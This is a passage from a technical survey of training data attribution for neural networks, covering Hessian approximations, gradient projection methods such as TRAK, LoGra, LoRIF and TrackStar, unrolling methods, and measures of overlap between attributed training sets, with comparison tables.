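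The table compares the costs for a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples. It leaves out the gradients of the training examples, which every method needs.

| Method | Preparation | Work per query | Extra memory | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | None | Often thousands of Hessian multiplications | Order $p$ | Stopping early, noise from small batches |
| Arnoldi | At least $r$ Hessian multiplications | Order $rp$ | Order $rp$ | Loss of low-curvature directions |
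| K-FAC | One pass over the data, two inversions per layer | Two matrix products per layer | Order $p$ | Layers, and inputs and output gradients, treated as independent |
| EK-FAC | A second pass over the data | Four matrix products per layer | Order $p$ | Wrong directions, layers treated as independent |
| DataInf | Length of each training gradient | Order $np$ | Order $p$ | Averaging inverses, worse in large layers |
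| Identity | None | None | None | No curvature |

### Restricting the parameters

Treating most of the parameters as constant also saves computation, because gradients and curvature then involve only the remaining ones. The last layer of a standard-size two-class BERT classifier has 1,538 parameters, so its Hessian has 2.4 million entries and a laptop can invert it exactly. Computing a gradient also takes less computation, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest layer included.

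Last-layer scores leave out whatever the example changed elsewhere in the network. In the models that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence was on average spread about evenly over the layers, so last-layer scores would miss most of it. The middle layers also captured more abstract patterns than those near the input or output. Using only the last layer can also make the attributions less specific to the query.

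When a developer trains only an adapter, however, the other parameters stay constant, so restricting attribution to the adapter leaves out nothing that training changed. *Bergson* supports this and reports that it makes each gradient orders of magnitude smaller. It also recommends considering how much computation attribution will need when choosing the adapter's rank. The resulting scores can only explain what the model learned in fine-tuning.

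### The case for simpler methods in 2021

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave good reason to doubt that the Hessian was worth computing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, using all 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 and a sample of 10,000 pairs from MNLI. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

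One study used LiSSA to compute influence functions for BERT's top five layers and for the last linear layer. Computing them for the whole model was infeasible, and LiSSA became less stable with each added layer. The study then compared how different methods ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 queries. The influence function and the gradient dot product gave similar rankings, as did their normalised versions. The rankings from five layers and from the last layer also correlated highly. Simple similarity search, which finds training examples whose features in the network are close to the query's, correlated only modestly with the gradient-based methods.

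On a GPU from 2015, one query took about 5 minutes with the top five layers, under 0.01 seconds with the last layer, and under 0.0001 seconds with similarity search. For all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, that is about 6 days with the top five layers, at most 18 seconds with the last layer, and at most 0.2 seconds with similarity search. Restricting the parameters to the last layer therefore saves nearly as much time as switching to similarity search.

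Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring examples affected the model's predictions. For each of 50 queries, they removed the top 50 or 500 training examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. All gradient-based methods in this test used only the last layer.

| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
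|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Similarity, Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Similarity, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Similarity, dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Influence function, normalised | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
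| Gradient dot product, normalised | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |

When 500 examples were removed, every method did far better than chance, and including the Hessian made no consistent difference. But 500 examples are 5 to 7% of the training set, too many to present as an explanation. When 50 were removed, the influence function on MNLI did about as well as random removal, whose standard deviation was around 0.02.

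Another test in the same paper, which bears more directly on overlap, used each training example as a query and checked whether the method ranked that example first. On SST-2, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always did. The influence function and the gradient dot product did so only 0.01% of the time, for about one example in the whole training set, because a few examples with very large gradients ranked first for any query. Normalisation raised the figure to about 96%, with or without the Hessian. So at least in the last layer, the Hessian did not prevent the same examples from recurring.

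Normalisation also mattered in a test of known shortcuts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined cases where a model wrongly concluded that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. A good method should trace this error to training pairs that also share many words. The average word overlap in the top-ranked pair was 0.43 for both the influence function and the gradient dot product, barely above the 0.40 for random pairs. It was 0.55 for their normalised versions and 0.56 for cosine similarity.

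### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

The agreement that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found in 2021 between influence functions and gradient dot products may partly result from how they used LiSSA. They made it converge with a large scaling factor, which corresponds to a small $\alpha$. Unless they also ran it for very many steps, the implicit damping of $1/(\alpha J)$ would have been large, and a heavily damped influence function is close to a gradient dot product. Wang and colleagues point out that in some public comparisons, influence functions with LiSSA did worse than dot products.

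More recently, Hong and colleagues tested how much the quality of the Hessian approximation matters, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 models for each setting to measure the LDS. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better. Next came the Gauss-Newton matrix with one block per layer, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The next table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total fall in LDS, in a network with eight layers.

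| Step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to one block per layer | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs (passes over the training data), when the model was still far from a minimum, dropping $R$ caused most of the loss in attribution quality, even though it hardly changed the measured error in the curvature. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the curvature between layers was the most harmful step. The percentages for 1,000 epochs are shares of a smaller total loss in quality, though, because the methods' scores moved closer together as training converged. Hong and colleagues did not test the identity matrix, so their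 results rank the approximations but don't show how much any of them improves on a plain dot product.

EK-FAC's advantage over K-FAC may not carry over to language models. In a comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC was the most consistent method and plain gradient similarity the weakest. They also tried EK-FAC on their largest model and measured what share of the top ten training sentences contained the grammatical construction that the query tested. The average was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC. However, this test is easier than predicting the effect of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also used damping, which hides errors in small curvatures, whereas Hong and colleagues used none.

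Wang and colleagues tested larger models and also found that more accurate approximations improve attribution. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with LiSSA-like steps, using EK-FAC to rescale them so that the flat directions converge sooner. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of their settings. The difference was especially large for a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA reached 0.6 when averaged over several trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. ASTRA has to run the extra steps for every query, but Wang and colleagues consider them a small addition to the computation needed to search the whole training set.

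In language models, the Hessian also changes which documents rank highest. Anders and colleagues compared influence rankings with a standard text search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the prompt and the model's response. The search shared 1% of its top 100 documents with influence scores based on gradients alone, and 11% with EK-FAC, which also uses an approximate Hessian. The two influence rankings must therefore differ in at least 10 of their top 100 documents, and probably in many more. EK-FAC's greater overlap with the text search doesn't show that its ranking is more accurate.

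A more accurate inverse Hessian would probably remove only part of the error in influence estimates. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.983 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run. ASTRA scores around 0.5 in many of Wang and colleagues' settings, which suggests that better approximations could close part of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from using only the final model, and a better approximation of its Hessian would not fix that.

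## Compressing gradients and reusing them across queries

Random projection maps gradients to fewer dimensions while roughly preserving their dot products. A program can then compute each training gradient once, store the projected version and reuse it for every later query.

### Random projection

One way to compress a gradient uses a matrix with $d$ rows and one column per parameter, where each entry is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Multiplying a gradient by this matrix and dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives a vector of $d$ numbers.

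A single row $r$ shows why dot products survive. It turns two gradients $g$ and $h$ into the numbers $r\cdot g$ and $r\cdot h$, whose product is

$$(r\cdot g)(r\cdot h)=\sum_i r_i^2\,g_ih_i+\sum_{i\neq j}r_ir_j\,g_ih_j.$$

Because $r_i^2=1$, the first sum is exactly $g\cdot h$. Each term of the second sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the second sum is zero on average. The dot product of the projected vectors is the average of this product over all $d$ rows.

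For example, $g=(2,1,0,1)$ and $h=(1,2,1,0)$ have a dot product of 4. The row $(+1,+1,-1,+1)$ turns them into 4 and 2, whose product is 8. The row $(+1,-1,-1,+1)$ turns them into 2 and −2, whose product is −4. The products average 4 over all 16 possible rows, with a standard deviation of 6. Averaging the products from 100 random rows reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, and using 10,000 rows reduces it to 0.06.

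That would be a silly way to compress four numbers, but the number of parameters hardly matters. In general the standard deviation of the error is at most

$$\|g\|\,\|h\|\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c^2}{d}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Halving the error takes four times as many dimensions, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion.

For two unrelated gradients of length 1, with $d=65{,}536$, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.004. That is small for one pair, but the largest of 365 million such errors would be around 0.023. A relevant passage whose true cosine is well below that could be hard to distinguish from unrelated ones. The error also grows with the lengths of the gradients, so an unrelated example with a very large gradient can get a high score by chance.

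### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined random projection with an old formula for logistic regression. They treat the trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Statisticians already had a good approximation for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. In simplified form, the score is

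$$\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z),$$

where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_z$ are the projected gradients of the model's output, $\Phi$ contains the projected gradients of all training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for $z$. The last factor lowers the scores of examples that the model already predicts with confidence. TRAK usually averages over several models to reduce noise.

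Datamodels are scores fitted to the results of thousands of retraining runs. Park and colleagues matched the LDS of datamodels on an image classifier and a BERT model in a hundredth to a thousandth of the time.

TRAK stores one vector per example and model. At four bytes per number, a vector with 65,536 dimensions takes up 262 KB. For a model with 1 billion parameters, a projection matrix with 65,536 rows would take up 8 TB even at one bit per entry, so a program has to generate it piece by piece.

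### LoGra and LoRIF

LoGra avoids the large matrix by multiplying each layer's inputs by one small random matrix and its output gradients by another before combining them, so it never holds the full gradient in memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting the inputs and output gradients to 64 dimensions each reduces the gradient from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. The two projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas a single matrix projecting the flattened gradient to the same size would have 69 billion.

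The two-sided projection can be less accurate than an ordinary one of the same size. If two examples have the same input to this layer but unrelated output gradients, the error is about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, for gradients of length 1. An ordinary projection to 4,096 dimensions would have an error of about 0.016.

LoRIF further compresses the projected gradient, a $d_2 \times d_1$ matrix, by approximating it as the product of two thin matrices. With rank 1, these are two vectors $u$ and $v$, so storage falls from $d_1d_2$ numbers to $d_1+d_2$. The dot product of two stored gradients is then $(u_q\cdot u_z)(v_q\cdot v_z)$.

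Li and colleagues found that a rank-1 approximation kept only 30 to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in GPT2-small and OLMo3-7B, and 55 to 74% in Apertus-70B. But the space it saves allows a larger projection. In their tests, quadrupling the projected dimension improved the scores more than quadrupling the rank, and it only doubles LoRIF's storage, whereas quadrupling the rank quadruples it.

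LoRIF also approximates the curvature matrix, which in full would take up more than 80 GB for one large layer of GPT2-small at the largest projection Li and colleagues used. It keeps the curvature in the $r$ directions where it is highest and treats it as zero in all others. LoRIF divides the gradient's components in those other directions by the damping term, whereas the Arnoldi method discards them.

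The next table shows their results for GPT2-small, with storage per example calculated from their totals. The uncompressed gradient of the linear layers would take 170 MB at two bytes per number.

| Method | Size of projection relative to gradient | Rank | Storage per example | LDS | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Not projected | Full | None | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoGra | 1/64 | Full | 2.65 MB | 0.312 | 211 s |
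| LoGra | 1/256 | Full | 0.66 MB | 0.214 | 56 s |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | Full | 0.17 MB | 0.137 | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 32 | 2.36 MB | 0.343 | 287 s |
| LoRIF | 1/16 | 1 | 77 KB | 0.207 | 26 s |
| LoRIF | 1/256 | 1 | 19 KB | 0.139 | 3 s |

LoRIF nearly matches LoGra's LDS with about a ninth of the storage, but accuracy is much lower with the smallest files. Curvature matters much more here than in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Plain dot products, which ignore curvature, had an LDS of only 0.058 on the same gradients that LoGra stored at 2.65 MB per example.

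Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score on OLMo3-7B, where retraining would have taken too much compute. The score measures how much the probability of the query's answer rises after one training step on the top-ranked examples. LoGra scored 0.55% with about 800 KB per example. LoRIF scored 0.50% with 40 KB and 0.99% with 316 KB.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF further to find fine-tuning examples that make a model less safe. They left out the curvature, computed gradients only in the last four blocks of layers, and stored 64 numbers per layer. Eight H100s processed 939,343 examples in about an hour. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with unsafe responses reduced the success rate of one jailbreak attack by up to 22%. Scores accurate enough for this filtering may still be too crude to pick the top ten examples for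 one prediction.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar for the 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 160 billion tokens. Its pipeline has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each training passage for all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each component by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. This is a rough curvature correction that treats every parameter separately.
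3. Project the result to 65,536 dimensions from two sides, as LoGra does.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a curvature matrix estimated from projected gradients. Queries get the same treatment, so each dot product contains $R^{-1}$.
5. Scale every vector to length 1, so that passages with large gradients lose their advantage.
6. Compute the dot product of the query with all 365 million passages and return the highest.

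The matrix $R$ is unusual because it mixes gradients from the training passages with gradients from the queries. With training gradients alone, Chang and colleagues kept retrieving passages that resembled the question template. Adding the query gradients weakens about 1,000 components that the queries share. Bergson's *Trackstar* page documents a single command that runs the whole pipeline and weakens 1,000 components by default.

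The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with Gecko, which compares text embeddings. They checked separately whether a retrieved passage stated the fact and whether training on it made the model more likely to give the answer. In the table, the mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. The tail-patch score in the last column measures the effect of training, averaged over separate training steps on each of the top ten passages.

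| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with the fact in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search is much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but TrackStar is better at finding text that affects the prediction. In a smaller test with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

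Some influential passages contain only part of the relevant information. When the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which came from a page about a comics podcast.

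The tail-patch score favours gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one gradient step, which is close to what a gradient dot product estimates. TrackStar's advantage might be smaller if one could measure it by retraining the 8-billion-parameter model without the retrieved passages.

Projection also limits TrackStar. Its results levelled off at around 65,536 dimensions for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but were still improving at that size for the 8-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues used no more dimensions because of memory limits.

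### Selecting components instead of projecting them

Another way to shorten a gradient is to keep only some of its components. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared this with random projection on a fine-tuned language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They paraphrased 988 training examples and checked whether each paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original's gradient than with those of other examples that shared many words. Each comparison involved five candidates, so chance accuracy was 20%.

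The full gradient identified the original 99.3% of the time. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the weight matrix that most improved accuracy, reached 99.8% with less than 5% of the parameters. In a harder version, where the model wrote its own answers to the paraphrased prompts, the full gradient found the original only 21.8% of the time, compared with about 36% for the best selection of matrices.

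Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly, so it did just as poorly on the harder test. Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that selection is preferable. However, the search chose the matrices for their accuracy on this task, so some of the gain may not carry over to new examples. Passing this task is also only a minimum requirement, since a method can recognise a paraphrase and still fail to predict the effect of retraining.

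Selection took about 4 hours on H100s, whereas the projections took over 900, or an estimated 300 if the gradients had been stored. This difference doesn't necessarily extend to smaller projections, because even the smallest had about 12 million dimensions, roughly 180 times as many as TrackStar's.

### Searching fewer examples or using a smaller model

Scoring a random 1% of the corpus takes 1% of the computation, but on average the sample misses 99% of the passages in a query's true top ten.

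Filtering training examples by text similarity before comparing gradients keeps the ones that look relevant. Hinterleitner and colleagues avoided over 99% of the gradient comparisons this way. But when the goal is explanation, the filter may remove the examples the attribution method was supposed to find. In Anders and colleagues' comparison, keeping only the text search's top 100 documents would have removed at least 89 of the 100 most influential ones.

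Small candidate sets can also make a method look better than it is. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per query, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, similar to earlier results. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the score fell to 0.001.

A third option is to compute the scores on a small proxy model and apply them to the large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. On ImageNet, scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target had an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for even smaller proxies.

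Khaddaj and colleagues have less direct evidence for language models. They trained models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared the models' losses. Models with 57 million parameters generally predicted which datasets would help a model with 760 million, using 175 times less compute. Even smaller models predicted poorly on two of the six test sets. These results support using small models as proxies to choose datasets, but identifying influential training examples is harder. Chang and colleagues found that as models grow, the influential passages state the relevant fact more often, so a small proxy would probably return different passages than a large model.

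### Training on the query

The influence function is symmetric if both examples use the same loss, so a step on the training example changes the query's loss by about as much as the same step on the query changes the training example's loss. One can therefore train the model briefly on the query and see which training examples' losses change, without computing any of those examples' gradients.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model for ten steps to lower the query's loss and, from the same starting point, train another for ten steps to raise it. They score each training example by the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models, so the scores don't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

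On a small model trained on Wikipedia, one training step on the top ten examples from Berdoz and colleagues' method changed the likelihood of the model's output by 78% on average, compared with 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar, which did about the same as random examples. Differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict Chang and colleagues'. Berdoz and colleagues counted changes in either direction, attributed whole generated sentences instead of short answers, and ran TrackStar without the part of $R$ that comes from the queries. They also retrained a model without the top examples for only four queries, and their method again had the largest effect.

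Training on the query saves computation only when there are very few queries. It takes two forward passes per training example for each query, or about $4pT$ operations for $p$ parameters and $T$ tokens. Computing the gradients takes about $6pT$, but once stored, they can be reused for every query. Two queries already require about $8pT$ operations, more than computing all the training gradients once.

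### Following the training run

The methods so far mostly use the finished model. Unrolling instead follows how an example's effect develops during training. Suppose the run has $T$ steps with batches of $B$ examples, and step $k$ uses $z$ at learning rate $\eta_k$. Without $z$, the parameters after that step would differ by $\frac{\eta_k}{B}g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of $z$ at the time. Each later step multiplies this difference by $I-\eta_jH_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. Adding up all the steps that used $z$ gives

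$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

Later training soon undoes the change an example makes to the parameters in directions with high curvature, but the change lasts in flat directions. The unrolling formula therefore accounts for when the model saw the example, how the learning rate changed, and whether training stopped early. It does not require the model to have reached a minimum, which is why unrolling matches retraining more closely than influence functions do.

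MAGIC computes this kind of derivative exactly. One backward pass scores all the training examples, but it starts from the query's gradient, so each query needs a separate pass. EK-FAC can reuse its approximate inverse Hessian for every query, whereas the long product of matrices in the unrolled formula has no comparably compact form.

SOURCE is a compromise. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, divide training into a few segments and treat the gradients and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the effect in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is proportional to

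$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

When $\sigma$ is large, this is nearly $1/\sigma$, as in the influence function. When $\sigma$ is small, it approaches $\eta K$, because training did not last long enough for a larger effect. With one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$, which gives a reason to choose that value.

Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn when each method used a single training run. It did particularly well for models that had not converged or had trained on two datasets in turn. With EK-FAC and $C$ checkpoints, SOURCE takes $C$ times as much computation as an influence function. It also has to recompute the training gradients for new queries, so they suggest combining it with stored projections when there are many queries.

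Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods when testing dattri-LLM. They trained three language models further on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence. The table shows the average correlation between attribution scores and the measured changes in loss, and the time each method took for 64 queries on one B200 GPU. AdamW-influence is a form of unrolling for the AdamW optimizer. Its masked versions keep a random set of gradient components in each layer and average the scores from ten such sets.

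| Method | GPT-2, 124M parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | OLMo-3, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 components per mask | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 components per mask | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, all components | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
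| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Not run (out of memory) |

Larger masks helped most on the largest model, where going from 512 to 8,192 components raised the correlation by almost 0.2 and took little more than twice as long. Masks suit this method because AdamW rescales each component separately, and a random projection would mix the components before the rescaling. Projection made little difference to EK-FAC on the two smaller models but lowered its correlation by 0.1 on the largest.

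SOURCE did better than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but worse on Qwen2.5, where it took nearly eight hours. These training runs had only 16 steps, and SOURCE's averages over segments may suit longer runs better. The short runs also kept unrolling practical, but MAGIC still took about 20 seconds per query on GPT-2, so 1,000 queries would take about five and a half hours.

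## How overlap between attributed sets is measured

Measuring overlap requires only the top-k sets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of $m$ queries, and takes almost no time compared with computing the attribution scores. Choosing what to count is harder, because quite different patterns of repetition can give the same number.

### Three measures

The distinct count is the number of different training examples in all the top-k sets together:

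$$D=\Bigl|\bigcup_{q} S_q\Bigr|.$$

The $m$ sets of $k$ examples have $mk$ places in total, filled from $n$ training examples, so the number of distinct examples $D$ is at least $k$ and at most the smaller of $mk$ and $n$. Some papers divide $D$ by $mk$ to get the fraction of places filled by examples that haven't appeared in an earlier set.

The mean Jaccard overlap compares the sets two at a time. For each pair of queries, it divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in at least one of them, and then averages over all pairs:

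$$J=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{q<r}\frac{|S_q\cap S_r|}{|S_q\cup S_r|}.$$

It is 0 if no two queries share an example and 1 if all queries have the same set.

The appearance count belongs to a single training example $z$. It is the number of top-k sets that contain $z$:

$$c(z)=\bigl|\{q: z\in S_q\}\bigr|.$$

Researchers who study nearest-neighbour search call this number the k-occurrence, and they call points with very high values hubs. Each training example has its own count, so papers use summary statistics. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points appear far more often than the rest. *GICDM* (2026) describes two other summaries: how much more often the top 1% of points appear than the average point, and the share of points that never appear. For top-k sets, the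 share that never appears is $1-D/n$.

The table uses four queries, each with two attributed training examples, to show what the overlap measures don't capture. The letters a to e stand for training examples.

| Top-2 sets of the four queries | Distinct count | Mean Jaccard overlap | Appearance counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ac, ad, ae | 5 | 0.33 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| ab, ab, cd, ce | 5 | 0.22 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
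| ab, ab, cd, cd | 4 | 0.33 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| ab, bc, cd, da | 4 | 0.22 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Example a is part of every explanation in the top row, but the distinct count is the same as in the row below, where no example appears more than twice. The mean Jaccard overlap of the top row is also the same as that of ab, ab, cd, cd, where the queries form two pairs and the explanations within each pair are identical. Only the appearance counts show that one example is in every explanation. However, these counts are the same for the bottom two rows, even though in one row every query shares its whole explanation with another query, and in the other no two explanations are the same.

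All three measures ignore the order within each set, the size of the scores, and the content of the queries. If the four queries were paraphrases of one question, a perfect method would presumably return nearly the same set four times, so a high value is suspicious only when the queries differ.

### Counts for 10,000 queries

Barshan and colleagues published distinct counts for two small image classifiers. One was a logistic regression on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The other was a convolutional network with 24,234 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of animals and vehicles. They found the training images with the highest positive influence scores for each of 10,000 test images, then counted how many different training images appeared across all the test images.

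These counts need a baseline, because even randomly chosen sets overlap. A random top-k set leaves out a given training example with probability $1-k/n$, and $m$ independent sets all leave it out with probability $(1-k/n)^m$. The expected distinct count is therefore

$$n\Bigl[1-\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{n}\Bigr)^{m}\Bigr]\;\approx\; n\bigl(1-e^{-mk/n}\bigr).$$

The last column of the table comes from this formula and not from Barshan and colleagues' paper.

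| Data and set size | Places to fill | Distinct images, influence functions | Distinct images, random sets (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 1 | 10,000 | 2,704 | about 9,210 |
| MNIST, top 5 | 50,000 | 4,984 | about 33,900 |
| CIFAR-10, top 1 | 10,000 | 2,279 | about 9,060 |
| CIFAR-10, top 5 | 50,000 | 4,869 | about 31,600 |

The random counts would have a standard deviation of less than 100, so luck cannot explain the difference. At top 5, influence functions used only about 15% as many different images as random sets would. More than 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images appeared in no explanation, compared with 37% expected by chance.

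Lengthening explanations from one example per query to five multiplied the number of places by five, but the number of different CIFAR-10 images only slightly more than doubled. With random sets, it would have grown by a factor of 3.5.

Random choice is only a reference point, since random sets explain nothing. A useful method could fall somewhat below this baseline because some test images resemble each other. But the normalised scores in the same paper came much closer to the baseline, with over 26,000 distinct images for CIFAR-10 at top 5, so these data and models do not make the low counts inevitable.

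The counts also don't show how the repetition is distributed. On CIFAR-10 at top 1, each of the 2,279 images might rank first for four or five queries, or one image might rank first for 7,722 queries and the other 2,278 for one query each. Barshan and colleagues give some evidence of strong hubs. One of their figures shows a row of different MNIST test digits that all have the same training image in first place. In a toy problem with points in a plane, they found that only six training examples ever ranked first, whatever the query.

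### When overlap is unavoidable

If $mk$ is larger than $n$, there are more places than training examples, so some examples must appear more than once whatever the method. Repeats become common by chance well before that. With randomly chosen sets, the number of distinct examples is 95% of the number of places when there are a tenth as many places as training examples, and 63% when the two numbers are equal. They are equal in Barshan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at top 5, which has 50,000 places and 50,000 training images.

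Distinct counts are therefore hard to compare across studies with different numbers of queries. A study with 100 queries will usually find a higher share of distinct examples than one with 10,000, even with the same method and model. The mean Jaccard overlap avoids this problem because for random sets it is about $k/(2n)$ regardless of the number of queries, or 0.00005 for CIFAR-10 at top 5. Appearance counts depend on the number of queries, but their baseline is easy to work out. In the CIFAR-10 test the average count is 1, and by chance the most frequent of the 50,000 images would appear in about seven or eight sets, so an image in 100 sets would clearly be a hub.

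Scoring only a sample of the training set raises the overlap expected by chance, because fewer candidates fill the same number of places. If Barshan and colleagues had scored only 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, each would appear in ten top-5 sets on average, and random sets would use practically all 5,000. A count of 4,869 distinct images would then be close to chance, although it is strong evidence of overlap with 50,000 candidates.

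The effect is smaller but noticeable at the sample sizes researchers use for language models. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) scored a random tenth of a fine-tuning dataset, about 86,600 examples, for 1,000 queries, and selected up to 25 examples per query. If 25 examples were chosen at random for each query, the number of distinct examples would be 87% of the 25,000 selections, compared with almost 99% if they were drawn from the whole dataset. Sampling therefore adds accidental overlap, and it also hides some of the real overlap.

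Chance explains very little of the overlap when the attributed sets have few places and there are many training examples to fill them. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts TracIn to image generators and reports the share of distinct images for only 16 queries. The random column again comes from the formula.

| Training data | Training images | Distinct share, top 10 | Distinct share, top 100 | Random sets, top 100 (calculated) |
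|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 59% | 44% | 99% |
| CelebA (faces) | 100,000 | 31% | 27% | 99% |
| ArtBench-2 (paintings and prints) | 10,000 | 29% | 25% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 73% | 64% | 98% |

With 16 queries, the lowest possible share of distinct examples is 6%, when every query has the same set. For CelebA, the 160 places in the 16 top-10 sets went to about 50 different faces, out of 100,000 candidates. The two datasets with the least variety, CelebA and ArtBench-2, also had the most overlap, some of which may be due to similar queries.

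### Class outliers

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, used versions of all three measures to study class outliers, which are high-loss training examples that partly resemble members of another class. They suspected that such examples appear in many explanations without explaining much.

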